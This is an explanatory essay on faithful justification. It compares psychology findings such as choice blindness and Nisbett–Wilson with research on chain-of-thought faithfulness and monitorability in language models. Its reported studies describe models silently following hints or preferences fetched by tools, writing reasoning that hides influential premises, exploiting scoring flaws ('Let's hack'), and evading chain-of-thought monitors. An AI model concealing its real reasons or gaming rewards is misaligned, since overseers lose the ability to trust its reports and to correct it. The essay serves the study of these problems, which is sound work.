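# Do an agent's stated reasons match its beliefs? Faithful justification and hidden dependencies between claims

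## What it means for stated reasons to match an agent's beliefs

A stated justification is the set of reasons that a person or an AI agent gives others for a claim or a decision. Nobody has time to master every subject, so people depend on the testimony of scientists and journalists. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) points out that they increasingly depend on the testimony of AI systems too. Listeners usually assume that a speaker relies on the reasons it gives, and that reasons which several speakers present as separate really are separate. Either assumption can fail even when every individual statement is true.

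*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) gives an example with two groups of three analysts, all of whom forecast that a firm will default on its debts. In the first group, one analyst has gone through the audited accounts, another has seen payment data from the firm's banks, and the third has interviewed its main suppliers. In the second group, the analysts give different and detailed arguments that all derive from one credit-rating report. A client who counts votes gets three from either group, but the second group has only one evidence root, meaning an original observation or document from which reports descend.

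Bara notes that the situation in the example also arises without cheating, when people or AI agents honestly summarise, translate or reformulate a source and pass the result on. An extra report from the same source can still be useful, since two readers can draw different things out of one document. Similar wording is poor evidence of a shared source, because independent observations can produce nearly identical reports.

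### Truth, sincerity, faithfulness and completeness

Suppose the analyst with the accounts misreads a footnote and overstates the firm's debt. Her justification is false, but she is sincere, meaning that she believes what she says, including what she says about her own reasons. Another analyst thinks the firm is sound but predicts default because he has bet against its shares. He is insincere even if the firm then defaults. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models, also distinguishes accuracy from honesty, since a model can have accurate beliefs and still be dishonest if it knowingly outputs something false.

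Truth and sincerity together are not enough for stated reasons to match an agent's beliefs. *Honesty and Its Limits* (Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward, 2026) repeats a case from Coleman and Kay in which John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. Her answer is true and she believes it, but she had a date with him the night before.

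A justification is faithful when its stated reasons are the speaker's operative premises, meaning the ones she actually relies on. Suppose the analyst with the accounts had read the credit-rating report a week earlier, and it had already settled her forecast. She finds weak cash flow in the accounts and believes it persuaded her, but she would have found another ground for the same forecast if the cash flow had been healthy. Her figures are true and she is sincere, so asking her to be more candid would not correct her mistake about her own reasons.

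Language models can also describe their reasoning in a way that doesn't match how they reached an answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers traced the way Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. It worked partly by something like a lookup table, matching a number near 36 with a number near 60. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying the one.

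A justification is complete if it includes every important operative premise. The supplier interviews may have influenced the analyst who cites them, but he might never have reached "default" without a debt figure from the rating report. Because he doesn't mention that figure, his account is faithful but incomplete. An account can also be complete without being faithful, as when an analyst lists everything he relied on but also includes economic indicators that made no difference to him.

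Barez and colleagues make completeness one of four conditions for faithfulness, along with each step mattering to the answer, the answer depending on the steps, and the reasoning being sound. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that this confuses incompleteness with unfaithfulness. A neural network computes in many parts at once, while prose presents one thing at a time, so any verbal account has to compress, and an omission may be only a result of that. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Barez and colleagues also accept that a faithful account can skip internal steps as long as it keeps the causally important ones. Still, the distinction is useful in practice, because a listener can often fix an incomplete account by asking for more detail, but this doesn't work if the speaker is unfaithful.

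Whether stated reasons match an agent's beliefs has little to do with how convincing they sound. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call the latter plausibility and use a thought experiment to show how badly it can mislead. They imagine a system that explains its answers by highlighting parts of a text, choosing random content words when it is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People who see the highlights will make better decisions, because highlighted punctuation looks silly and makes them distrust the wrong answers, yet the highlights reflect nothing about how the system decided. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgements of an explanation's quality measure only its plausibility.

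*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) supports the distinction experimentally. Models had to edit a text so that their own decision about it would change. Larger models were more faithful, meaning that their edits changed the decision more often. A prompt that steered the models through a rationale made the edits smaller and closer to human reasoning but less faithful.

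Faithfulness comes in degrees, too. Jacovi and Goldberg think a strictly faithful explanation will probably never be found, and they would rather ask how faithful an explanation is and on which inputs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) takes the same view and proposes crediting an explanation in proportion to the correct predictions it yields about the model's behaviour under changed conditions.

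### What it takes to rely on a premise

Having a good reason is different from acting on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Reasons for Action* distinguishes normative reasons, which favour an action, from motivating reasons, which the agent takes to favour it and is guided by. A company's accounts might give an analyst an excellent normative reason to expect a default, even if they play no part in why she expects one.

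What causes a belief isn't always a reason for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Epistemic Basing Relation* includes the philosopher Alvin Plantinga's example of a man who suddenly sees Sylvia, gets rattled, spills tea on his leg and comes to believe that his leg hurts. Seeing Sylvia helped cause the belief, but it isn't his evidence for it. Philosophers have proposed several ways to exclude such causal chains but haven't agreed on one.

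*Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017) describes a simpler account that is enough for most of a listener's purposes. On this account, a belief rests on a reason if the believer is disposed to revise or drop the belief on losing the reason. An operative premise is much the same, since withdrawing it changes the conclusion. A change in confidence should count too. If an analyst learns that the accounts are forged and her estimate of default falls from 80% to 50%, she was relying on the accounts.

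The simple test gives the wrong answer when two premises would each suffice alone. Suppose the analyst with the bank data has also read the accounts, and either would have convinced her. She would still predict default if she lost either one, so by the simple test she relied on neither. That can't be right, because she had nothing else to go on. Philosophers call this overdetermination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it to a table with four legs at the corners and a fifth in the middle, which would stand on either the four or the one, and concludes that such a belief rests on both reasons.

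The obvious fix is to withdraw premises in combination. Once the accounts are gone, removing the bank data does change the forecast, and vice versa, so both premises count as operative. Kevin McCain's theory of basing, which the encyclopedia sets out, likewise tests each reason with redundant causes set aside. But the number of combinations doubles with each added premise, so ten premises already have 1,024 subsets. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, notes that testing every combination of a neural network's components is infeasible.

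*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) describes the same problem in the reasoning that models write out. According to the paper, if a model has *k* separate routes to an answer and each is sufficient, deleting one step can disrupt at most 1/*k* of them, so genuine reasoning can look as though it played no part in the answer. How often this happens is uncertain. Mueller observes that causes inside a neural network usually add to one another, so removing one usually still has a visible effect. As of 2024, Mueller knew of no confirmed case in a large language model where several causes acted at once and each was fully sufficient.

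By then, researchers had found backup components in language models, which do nothing until another component fails. Philosophers have argued over the human equivalent since Keith Lehrer's story of the superstitious lawyer. The lawyer believes a client is innocent because of a card reading, and later finds a complicated but correct argument for the client's innocence. Without the cards, the argument could never have overcome the lawyer's emotions. Marshall Swain held that the belief is also based on the argument, since the argument would have caused it in the right circumstances. Alvin Goldman thought it wrong to say that a lawyer who relies solely on the cards has a justified belief.

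I<br>

### What "belief" can mean for a language model

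## The view that stated reasons are a usable guide to real ones

Most people who trust stated reasons claim only that a speaker's account of its reasons usually contains enough of the truth for a listener to act on. Few think such accounts are complete or strictly faithful. With language models, most of the evidence concerns the chain of thought, which is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, examines whether this text is informative enough for developers to monitor a model in practice. METR suggests thinking of it as a scratchpad, which people don't use to explain themselves but which can still reveal a lot about how they worked out an answer.

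### Tasks too hard to do silently

The main argument for this view starts from the structure of language models. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) sets it out in a position paper with contributors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and many other organisations. Nearly all leading models use the Transformer architecture, which passes each word or word fragment through a fixed stack of layers. Within the stack, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. An early layer can use an intermediate result from a later layer only if the model writes the result down and reads it back. So a model can take only a limited number of consecutive steps without writing, and any longer chain of reasoning has to pass through the text.

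Korbak and colleagues conclude that on sufficiently difficult tasks, Transformers must use the chain of thought as working memory, and that humans can understand it by default. They call this the externalized reasoning property. The claim about working memory follows from the architecture, but the claim about understanding depends on training, since models learn from human writing and tend to keep using words as humans do. Developers also usually reward reasoning models for their final answers without grading the steps, which puts less pressure on models to produce steps that look good. Models that exploit a flaw in their scoring have often made this explicit in their steps, with phrases such as "Let's hack".

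Models also write out a lot of reasoning that they could have done silently. Korbak and colleagues rely less on this tendency, because training could weaken it and a model that knows about the monitoring could suppress it.

In *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the argument. Models in earlier experiments had followed hints without mentioning them. Emmons's team argued that those hints were too simple to require any steps, so the model could write a rationalisation for an answer it already had. They then used a hint that revealed the answer only after a calculation. Models chose the hinted answer barely more often than they did without the hint, and when they did follow the hint, they wrote out the calculation.

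Dhoot repeated the experiment in 2026 on 11 models from six families. With simple hints, models silently took the suggested answer more often than they chose it without a hint, by 3 to 38 percentage points depending on the model. With a hint that required converting letters to numbers and doing arithmetic on them, the largest difference was 5 points. Dhoot notes that this smaller effect could mean either that models couldn't decode the harder hint or that having to reason about a hint made them less likely to use it silently.

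METR's study avoids that problem by using only clues that the models could decode and usually did use, with the help of a rather unnatural prompt. The researchers gave each model maths problems that it had failed in all ten attempts, together with a clue to the answer, so a correct answer meant that the model had used the clue. They classed a clue as requiring written steps if the model gave the right answer a probability of 1% or less when answering immediately. In 21,272 runs with such clues, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue.

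That figure rests on a relaxed standard. METR counts a run as faithful if the text shows every major step from clue to answer, even if the model gives a false account of where the clue came from. In METR's example, the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. When METR checked only whether models acknowledged the clue, they did not do so reliably, even with complex clues. Text like the dream example would help a reader check the arithmetic but mislead one trying to trace the answer to its source.

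A suspicious reader can do better. METR gave another model the problem, the steps and the answer, but not the clue, and had it judge whether the solver had used one. It caught 99.3% of the runs with a clue and wrongly flagged about 4% of those without. It did nearly as well on clues so easy that models often failed to mention them. This is good evidence that the text is informative, but the detector examined it for signs of how the model reached its answer, and most listeners don't treat a justification that way.

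Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, offer a measure that is easier to apply. They had a language model grade the steps written out for correct answers to very hard questions. It graded them for legibility and for coverage, meaning whether the steps contain all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. Five reasoning models scored between 97% and 99.9% on legibility and between 95% and 99.4% on coverage. As Emmons and colleagues acknowledge, neither grade measures faithfulness. The steps can contain a sufficient argument for an answer that the model reached in some other way.

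### Whether the answer depends on the steps

A more direct test is to damage a model's reasoning steps and see whether its answer changes. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, did this with three fairly small models from the Gemma, Llama and DeepSeek families. Only the DeepSeek model was trained specifically for reasoning. The questions came from GSM8K (school arithmetic), MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions) and BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning puzzles).

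Jia and Mu took a model's correct step-by-step answers and inserted an error into one step of each, a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. In arithmetic problems they changed a number or an operation. In other questions they confidently asserted a wrong answer, ruled out the right one, reversed a conclusion, contradicted a fact or added a misleading analogy. They then deleted everything after the altered step and made the model continue from there. The model could ignore the error, correct it or follow it to a wrong answer. The table gives the share of continuations that ended in a wrong answer, with the model's ordinary accuracy on the same set of questions in brackets.

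| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

Gemma's and Llama's answers depended more on the written steps when the questions were harder. The comparison across question sets is not quite fair, because the original design put numerical errors only into GSM8K. Jia and Mu therefore put numerical errors into Gemma's steps on a hard arithmetic task from BIG-Bench Hard, and 64.5% of continuations went wrong, against 3.9% on GSM8K. Verbal errors on GSM8K misled Gemma only 6.5% of the time. Difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the variation that their statistical model explained, and the kind of error for 0.8%. Even within MMLU, where the format never changes, the rate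 of wrong continuations ranged from 7.5% on high-school psychology to 53.7% on global facts.

The figures for BIG-Bench Hard are probably too high. Two people relabelled 500 continuations without seeing the automatic labels. In the randomly drawn part of that sample, they found that 24% of the BIG-Bench Hard continuations had followed the error, compared with 44% according to the automatic labels. Their rates for MMLU and GSM8K were 15% and 0%, so the order of the three benchmarks is unchanged.

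DeepSeek fits the pattern less well. It followed errors less often on MMLU than on GSM8K, but its accuracy was higher on MMLU only because GSM8K was unusually hard for it. Jia and Mu also had to discard many of its shorter MMLU answers. They suspect that training for reasoning taught it to check its own work. If so, a low rate of following errors doesn't mean that the model ignored its steps, since it has to read a mistake to correct it.

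The same results support an objection to the necessity argument, which is that easy tasks need no written steps. On GSM8K, Gemma reached the right answer in about 96% of continuations despite the error, and it rarely mentioned the error. Its answers therefore depended little on what its written working said. Many questions people ask an AI system or an analyst are easy in this sense, and the necessity argument gives no reason to trust the explanations that come with the answers.

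Even when a chain of thought includes the steps that determined the answer, a reader also cannot easily pick them out. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) stopped models after each step of a maths solution, generated 50 continuations, and recorded how often the model reached its original answer. In one geometry problem, a step in which the model wondered whether it had made an error in the set-up did not change this rate. A very similar step, about a possible error in the coordinates of one point, raised it from about 52% to 94%. Language models asked to identify the important steps did better than chance but fell well short of what was achievable. Special training improved their performance a lot on solutions that ended in a wrong answer, but only a little on correct ones.

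### Premises that work through the steps without appearing in them

Jia and Mu measured whether the steps constrain the answer, not whether they report how the model computed it. Korbak and colleagues recognized this gap, writing that a model might use words with private meanings, or write only harmless-looking reasoning and keep the incriminating part hidden.

*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) reports a more ordinary version of the problem. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the records of thyroid patients and asked it to choose among ten diagnoses. They kept only cases in which the model gave the correct diagnosis a probability below 1% when made to answer immediately, so it could not have been rationalising an answer it already had. They then sampled the model's answers many times with and without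 one fact in the record, such as the patient's sex.

This gives a minimum for how often the fact mattered. If the model is right with probability *p*₁ when the fact is present and *p*₀ when it is absent, the fact contributed to at least (*p*₁ − *p*₀)/*p*₁ of the correct answers. With rates of 50% and 40%, for example, the minimum is a fifth. The average minimum was 19% for the patient's sex and 24% for an entry headed "query on thyroxine". The model almost never used either fact in its written reasoning.

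Bürger and colleagues tested whether these facts affected the answer only at the end, after the steps were written, as a defender of the necessity argument could claim. They took steps that the model had written without the fact, held them fixed, and inserted the fact at the point where the model had settled on an answer. The fact then had only about 7% of its full effect in the case of sex, and 14% in the case of thyroxine. Most of the influence must have come through the steps as the model wrote them, even though they didn't mention the fact.

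Zaman and Srivastava report a similar finding but draw a more favourable conclusion. They found that steps in a chain of thought that never mention a hint can still carry its influence to the answer, and they take this as a reason not to dismiss such steps as unfaithful. That is fair if the question is whether the steps affect the answer. But a stated justification is useful to a listener because it names the premises the answer depends on, and a listener can't examine a premise that shapes the reasoning without being stated.

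Bürger and colleagues still expect the necessity argument to hold when a model has to devote a long run of consecutive processing to one particular factor. This fits the evidence that METR's complex clues took visible work to decode, whereas a patient's sex can tilt a series of small judgements without any extra work. It may also explain why Anthropic's own hint experiments found lower faithfulness on average for harder questions, although the argument at first seems to predict the opposite. Faithfulness seems to depend on how hard the *premise* is to use, and a hint that gives the answer outright is easy to use however hard the question is. The analyst who derived her forecast from forty pages of accounts would probably have to show some of the derivation, but if the credit-rating report had only made her read each doubtful figure pessimistically, she could leave the report out without any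 effort at concealment.

The range of tasks that require written steps is also shrinking. Dhoot found that most of the models tested needed steps for multi-digit multiplication, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) write in *Monitorability Is Trainable* that recent progress in silent reasoning is already casting doubt on the future of chain-of-thought monitoring. For now, models' habit of writing out their reasoning partly makes up for this. In Dhoot's tests, the rate at which models followed hints without mentioning them never exceeded 30% for any combination of model and task, even where the model could have decoded the hint silently. Anwar and colleagues also note that Google's Gemini 4 Argon generally writes out its reasoning, though it can hold information back when told to. Relying on this habit means trusting the model's disposition, as one would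 trust an honest person, rather than a limit on what it can do.

### Holding a speaker to its reasons

Another argument for trusting stated reasons, which applies to people as much as to machines, is that giving a reason commits the speaker to it, and others can hold the speaker to that commitment in similar cases. An analyst who predicts that a firm will default because of weak cash flow can expect her client to ask about a second firm with equally weak cash flow. If she won't predict default there too, she has to withdraw her reason or add to it, and the client learns that cash flow alone did not determine her first forecast.

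In *A dialogue model of belief*, Douglas Walton, a philosopher of argumentation, gives a formal account of this kind of exchange. He borrows the logician C. L. Hamblin's notion of a commitment, a proposition that someone has gone on record as accepting. In Walton's dialogues, each assertion enters the speaker's commitment store. If the listener asks "Why S?", the speaker must either give up S or offer a statement that implies S, which also enters the store. The listener can add a further proposition by showing that it is an immediate consequence of statements already in the store, and the speaker can't disown it while keeping the statements that imply it. A separate, hidden part of the store holds commitments that the speaker has never voiced, and questioning gradually reveals them.

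On this account, a belief is a special kind of commitment. A listener may infer that a speaker believes something if the speaker is committed to it, does not easily retract it under critical questioning, and uses it as a premise in arguing and in deciding what to do. Walton lists eight kinds of supporting evidence, including emphatic assertion, resistance to refutation, readiness to give evidence when challenged, and a close connection between the proposition and the speaker's goals. This is an inference to the best explanation, so it can be wrong, and the listener also has to consider whether lying, self-deception or hypocrisy would explain the same behaviour.

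The model has practical appeal for anyone dealing with AI agents. Someone designing a system of interacting agents usually can't inspect the ones that other teams built, but can record what each one asserts and check those assertions for consistency. This record is useful even if the agents have no beliefs.

Walton's approach is weaker as a guide to a speaker's real reasons, because people can defend what they don't believe. Walton repeats an example of an investor who believes, deep down, that only the stockbroker is likely to win, but out of greed accepts the broker's forecast of a huge profit. A barrister might show most of the eight signs while defending a client she thinks is guilty. Anyone with a motive and some skill can easily keep arguing for a claim, so the speaker's own decisions are the best of Walton's evidence. Even a sincere speaker can be mistaken about her own reasons, like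 the analyst who cited the weak cash flow.

Language models make the difficulty worse, since they will argue for whichever side they are given. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, had pairs of models take sides on moral dilemmas and safety questions and debate for ten rounds. Each model stated its position before and after the debate, and GPT-5's stated position shifted in 54.7% of cases. Under Walton's scheme, a statement counts as a belief only if the speaker doesn't give it up easily under questioning, so by that test many of GPT-5's initial answers were not beliefs.

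### Whether actions match words

If a speaker's words are weak evidence of what they believe, a listener can look at what they do. Geng and colleagues gave the same models tasks in which each available action implied a position. For instance, a model that had said whether a hospital should take a ventilator from one patient to save others might have to choose between a tool that moved the ventilator and one that left it in place. Another language model then judged which position the choice expressed.

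Geng and colleagues conclude that shifts in stated belief often carry over into behaviour, but they also describe a partial misalignment between the two. After debate, GPT-5's statements shifted in 54.7% of cases and its actions in 40.6%. The figures were 44.4% and 23.9% for DeepSeek V3.1, and 24.4% and 17.8% for GPT-OSS-120B. Claude Sonnet 4's actions shifted more often than its statements, at 40.0% compared with 24.9%.

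If both measures cover the same questions, Claude's actions must have shifted without any change in its stated position in at least 15% of cases, the difference between its two average rates, and GPT-5 must have changed its stated position without changing its action in at least 14%. The true figures could be much higher, because the questions on which a model's actions shifted may not be the ones on which its stated position did.

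Words and actions also responded to different things. When one model tried to persuade another, its technique (such as citing facts or appealing to empathy) clearly affected the stated positions of GPT-5 and Claude but had no detectable effect on their actions. Statements shifted in the first few rounds, while actions kept changing as the conversation grew longer. The statistical comparison included only two models, so it could have missed a real effect on actions, but the results don't suggest that words and actions express a single belief.

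Geng and colleagues also had models read long political texts. Grok 4's stated positions shifted by 27.2% after reading. Blanking out up to 200 of the sentences most relevant to each question did not consistently reduce the shift. On a smaller set of questions, Grok 4 shifted on 90% after reading conservative texts, with or without those sentences. The researchers chose the sentences by similarity of meaning, so they may have missed some important ones. Still, a model that cited the relevant passages to justify its new position would probably have been giving a reason that made little difference.

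Even if an agent's actions always matched its statements, that would mainly show that it believes its conclusions, not that it reached them for the reasons it gives. An analyst who forecasts that a firm will default and sells her shares in it probably does expect a default, but she would sell whether the firm's accounts or its credit-rating report had persuaded her. Her client would learn more about her reasons by checking whether her explanation predicts her forecasts in new cases, such as a firm with healthy accounts and a bad rating.

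## The view that stated reasons are mostly produced after the decision

On this view, people and language models usually reach a conclusion by processes they can't observe, and come up with reasons when asked. The reasons may still be right, but then the speaker has guessed correctly what caused the decision, and would sound just as sure if the guess were wrong. Psychologists tested this on people decades before anyone tested it on language models, and the two sets of experiments are similar in many ways.

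### Guessing at one's own reasons

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment they presented to shoppers as a consumer survey. They asked 52 people which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewers asked whether position could have had an effect, nearly everyone denied it.

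*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that this tests whether people know the causes of a decision, whereas introspection is about the process of deciding. The objection has some force. If a pair looked better knitted because it was last, a shopper who cited the knit was giving a reason she had relied on, and had missed only why the knit looked better to her. The pair's position would then be a cause of her belief but not evidence for it, like the sight of Sylvia in Plantinga's example.

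An older experiment by Norman Maier, which Nisbett and Wilson retell, is harder to explain away. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to reach one while holding the other, and asked people to tie them together in several ways. Most couldn't find the last solution, which was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. Maier then casually set a cord in motion as he walked past, and people typically solved the problem within 45 seconds. Slightly less than a third acknowledged the hint, even under persistent questioning. Maier had also shown some of them a useless hint beforehand, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of these people credited it and denied that the real hint had played any part.

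Nisbett and Wilson argue that people asked for their reasons consult a theory about what usually causes such a response and report whatever fits. If so, an outsider who knows the situation should give much the same account as the person who made the decision. They cite experiments by Bibb Latané and John Darley, who found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when other witnesses are present. Participants insisted that the others had made no difference, and people who only heard the experiments described predicted that other witnesses would have no effect. On this theory, explanations are accurate when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. The analyst cites weak cash flow, which anyone would expect to influence a default forecast, so her explanation would sound the same whether or not it influenced hers.

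These studies don't show how often people are wrong about their reasons in ordinary life. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they add that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. An early critique also faulted the statistics in several of the studies, and its reanalysis of one found clear evidence that participants did have access to their mental processes.

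### Defending a choice one did not make

Nisbett and Wilson could show that a group's explanations were wrong, but usually not that any particular person's was. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to show this for individuals in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had just rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 46 of the 354 switches (13%) at the time. Counting every form of detection, including what participants said in a later interview, the figure was at most 26%.

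Johansson and colleagues call this choice blindness. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a switch found the post-switch explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as the ordinary ones. Some participants cited features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman, which can't have been reasons for the original choice. But others gave reasons that fitted only the face they had really chosen. One person, holding a picture of a solemn woman, said he had picked her because she smiled.

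Johansson told the British Psychological Society that the later interviews ruled out the possibility that participants had noticed but were too polite or nervous to say so. The effect also extends beyond faces. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall, 2010) describes a similar trick with jam and tea, in which people explained their choice while again tasting or smelling what was supposedly the sample they had chosen. They detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when cinnamon-apple jam was swapped with bitter grapefruit.

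Johansson and colleagues mention a radical reading, in which invented reasons are the norm and truthful ones need special evidence, but their experiment doesn't establish it. The participants seem to have based their explanations partly on the photograph in front of them. Outside a laboratory, what people have in front of them is nearly always what they chose, so explanations built this way would be right much more often, though the speaker would have no better grounds for them.

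Faces and jam are also matters of taste, for which few people have worked-out reasons. In *The Illusion of Argument Justification*, Fisher and Keil asked 95 people to rate, from 1 to 7, how well they could justify their positions on controversial issues such as capital punishment and universal health care. The participants then wrote out their best arguments on four of the issues and rated themselves again, and the average fell from 4.40 to 3.72. Even the lower ratings were probably generous, since in a follow-up, independent judges gave an average of 3.31 to arguments that their writers had rated at 4.03. People who cared more about the issues gave themselves higher ratings, but the judges did not find their arguments significantly better.

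People often hold a position, and feel able to defend it, before they have the argument ready. This is only indirect evidence about their real reasons, because someone can believe something for good reasons and still explain it badly. For example, a doctor who recognises a disease at a glance might do poorly on Fisher and Keil's test.

### Asking what would change the speaker's mind

Another way to check a stated reason is to ask whether the person would change their mind if it no longer applied. In *Is That Your True Rejection?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky describes people who dismiss his ideas about superintelligent AI and, when asked why, reply that he has no PhD. Some tell him to come back when he has one. If they would then just look for another objection, the missing PhD was not their "true rejection".

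A natural objection is that a person may have several reasons, none of them decisive. Suppose a bank turns down a loan because it has moderate doubts about the firm's cash flow, its managers and its market. Better cash flow alone wouldn't get the firm the loan, but the bank was not making an excuse when it cited cash flow. The remedy is to ask the speaker to list every objection in advance and say whether meeting them all would be enough. Even this test can fail if the answer is worded imprecisely. Someone who promises to believe in miracles if a reputable scientific journal reports one might be shown an issue from 1880, and could still refuse to believe without having been insincere.

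The answer to "Would you change your mind?" is also a report about one's own mind, and such reports can be wrong. Latané and Darley's participants said, incorrectly, that other people's presence had not affected them. The test is much more convincing when someone actually faces the objection and we see whether they change their mind. That is rarely possible with people, because they remember the first conversation. Researchers can test a language model's reasons far more systematically, because it can answer the same question a thousand times with one detail changed and no memory of earlier attempts.

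### How a hint experiment works

In a typical hint experiment, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that an expert thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its reasoning mentions the expert. If the model justifies B on other grounds without mentioning the expert, they count the reasoning as unfaithful.

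A model's answers also vary from run to run, so researchers have to subtract the cases in which it would have picked B anyway, as Bürger and colleagues did with the thyroid patients.

Nisbett and Wilson had to make the same correction in a very similar experiment on people. They had 81 students memorise pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later asked them to name things such as a detergent. The pairs doubled the share of students who gave the intended answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. Students almost never volunteered the word pairs as a reason, preferring explanations like "My mother uses Tide". When asked about the pairs directly, about a third said the pairs had probably affected their answers. But such reports don't prove that the students had noticed the real cause. For some target words nobody reported an effect, while for another, 2.44 times as many students reported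 one as the pair had probably influenced.

Language models did poorly in early tests of whether their stated reasons were faithful. Du and colleagues report that Turpin and colleagues in 2023 and Chen and colleagues in 2025 found that models frequently followed a hint without mentioning it. Šekrst (2026), in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest*, summarises the 2025 result as disclosure in "well under 20% of cases", giving a single figure for six kinds of hint.

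Rates of acknowledgment are higher in some more recent experiments, but they depend heavily on the grading method. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that reasoning models acknowledged hints 69.7% of the time according to a language model judge, and 82.6% according to an automated pipeline based partly on matching text patterns. The two methods differed by 43 percentage points on hints that appealed to the models' tendency to agree with the user. The models also acknowledged some hints in their reasoning but not in their answers, which are the only part many users read.

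Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6. Their hints were closer to what an AI agent meets in normal use. Each hint revealed a preference of the user's rather than suggesting an answer. One example was the user's political leanings before a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The preference appeared either in the user's message or in material fetched by a tool, such as emails or browser history. Some versions summarised it and others left the model to infer it. The researchers counted only cases in which the model took no firm position without the hint. They then checked whether the model's reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer, which is a stricter standard than mentioning the preference.

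All 15 models stated this decision less often when the preference came from a tool than when it came from the user, and less often when they had to infer the preference. The gap between tool and user ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B, so OLMo stated the decision in at most 23% of the answers that followed a tool's preference. But OLMo seldom followed such preferences, so it did not adopt many of them silently. As a share of all answers to prompts with a hint, silent adoption was 3 to 21 points more common with tools, depending on the model. A second judge gave higher disclosure rates for every model but confirmed the main comparisons.

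This matters for hidden dependencies because agents get much of their information from tools. An agent that retrieves the credit-rating report while researching a firm may be less likely to say that the report swayed it than if the client had pasted the same text into the conversation. Gema and colleagues instructed the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source, but this did not reliably help. The gap in silent adoption narrowed for seven models and widened for four. In four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the models became less open about preferences in the user's message.

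Gema and colleagues also had another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, judge whether each answer had been tailored to a preference. It scored between 0.71 and 0.73, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Giving it the reasoning as well as the answer raised its score by only 0.01 to 0.02 when the preference came from the user, and by no detectable amount when it came from a tool. A weaker monitor, GPT-4o-mini, gained slightly more, 0.02 to 0.03. METR's detector, by contrast, caught nearly every run in which a model had used a clue to a hard maths problem. A model can follow a preference without working anything out, so the preference leaves much less trace in the text.

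### Writing on after reaching an answer

Hint experiments show that a model can leave out something that influenced it, but they don't show when the model settled on its answer. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied this timing in two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They call reasoning performative when a model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were still working it out.

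The researchers cut the reasoning off at successive points and tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways. They trained a probe, a small classifier, to read the answer from the model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes text. They also made the model answer immediately, and they used a separate language model to judge whether the text so far had committed to an answer. If the first two methods succeed long before the third, the model has an answer that its written reasoning hasn't yet revealed.

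On MMLU, whose questions mostly test recall, the probe was at least 90% confident of the final answer from the start and never fell below that level in 215 of 522 responses by DeepSeek-R1. Asked what the term "New World Order" meant, the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence didn't change. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the answer usually emerged gradually.

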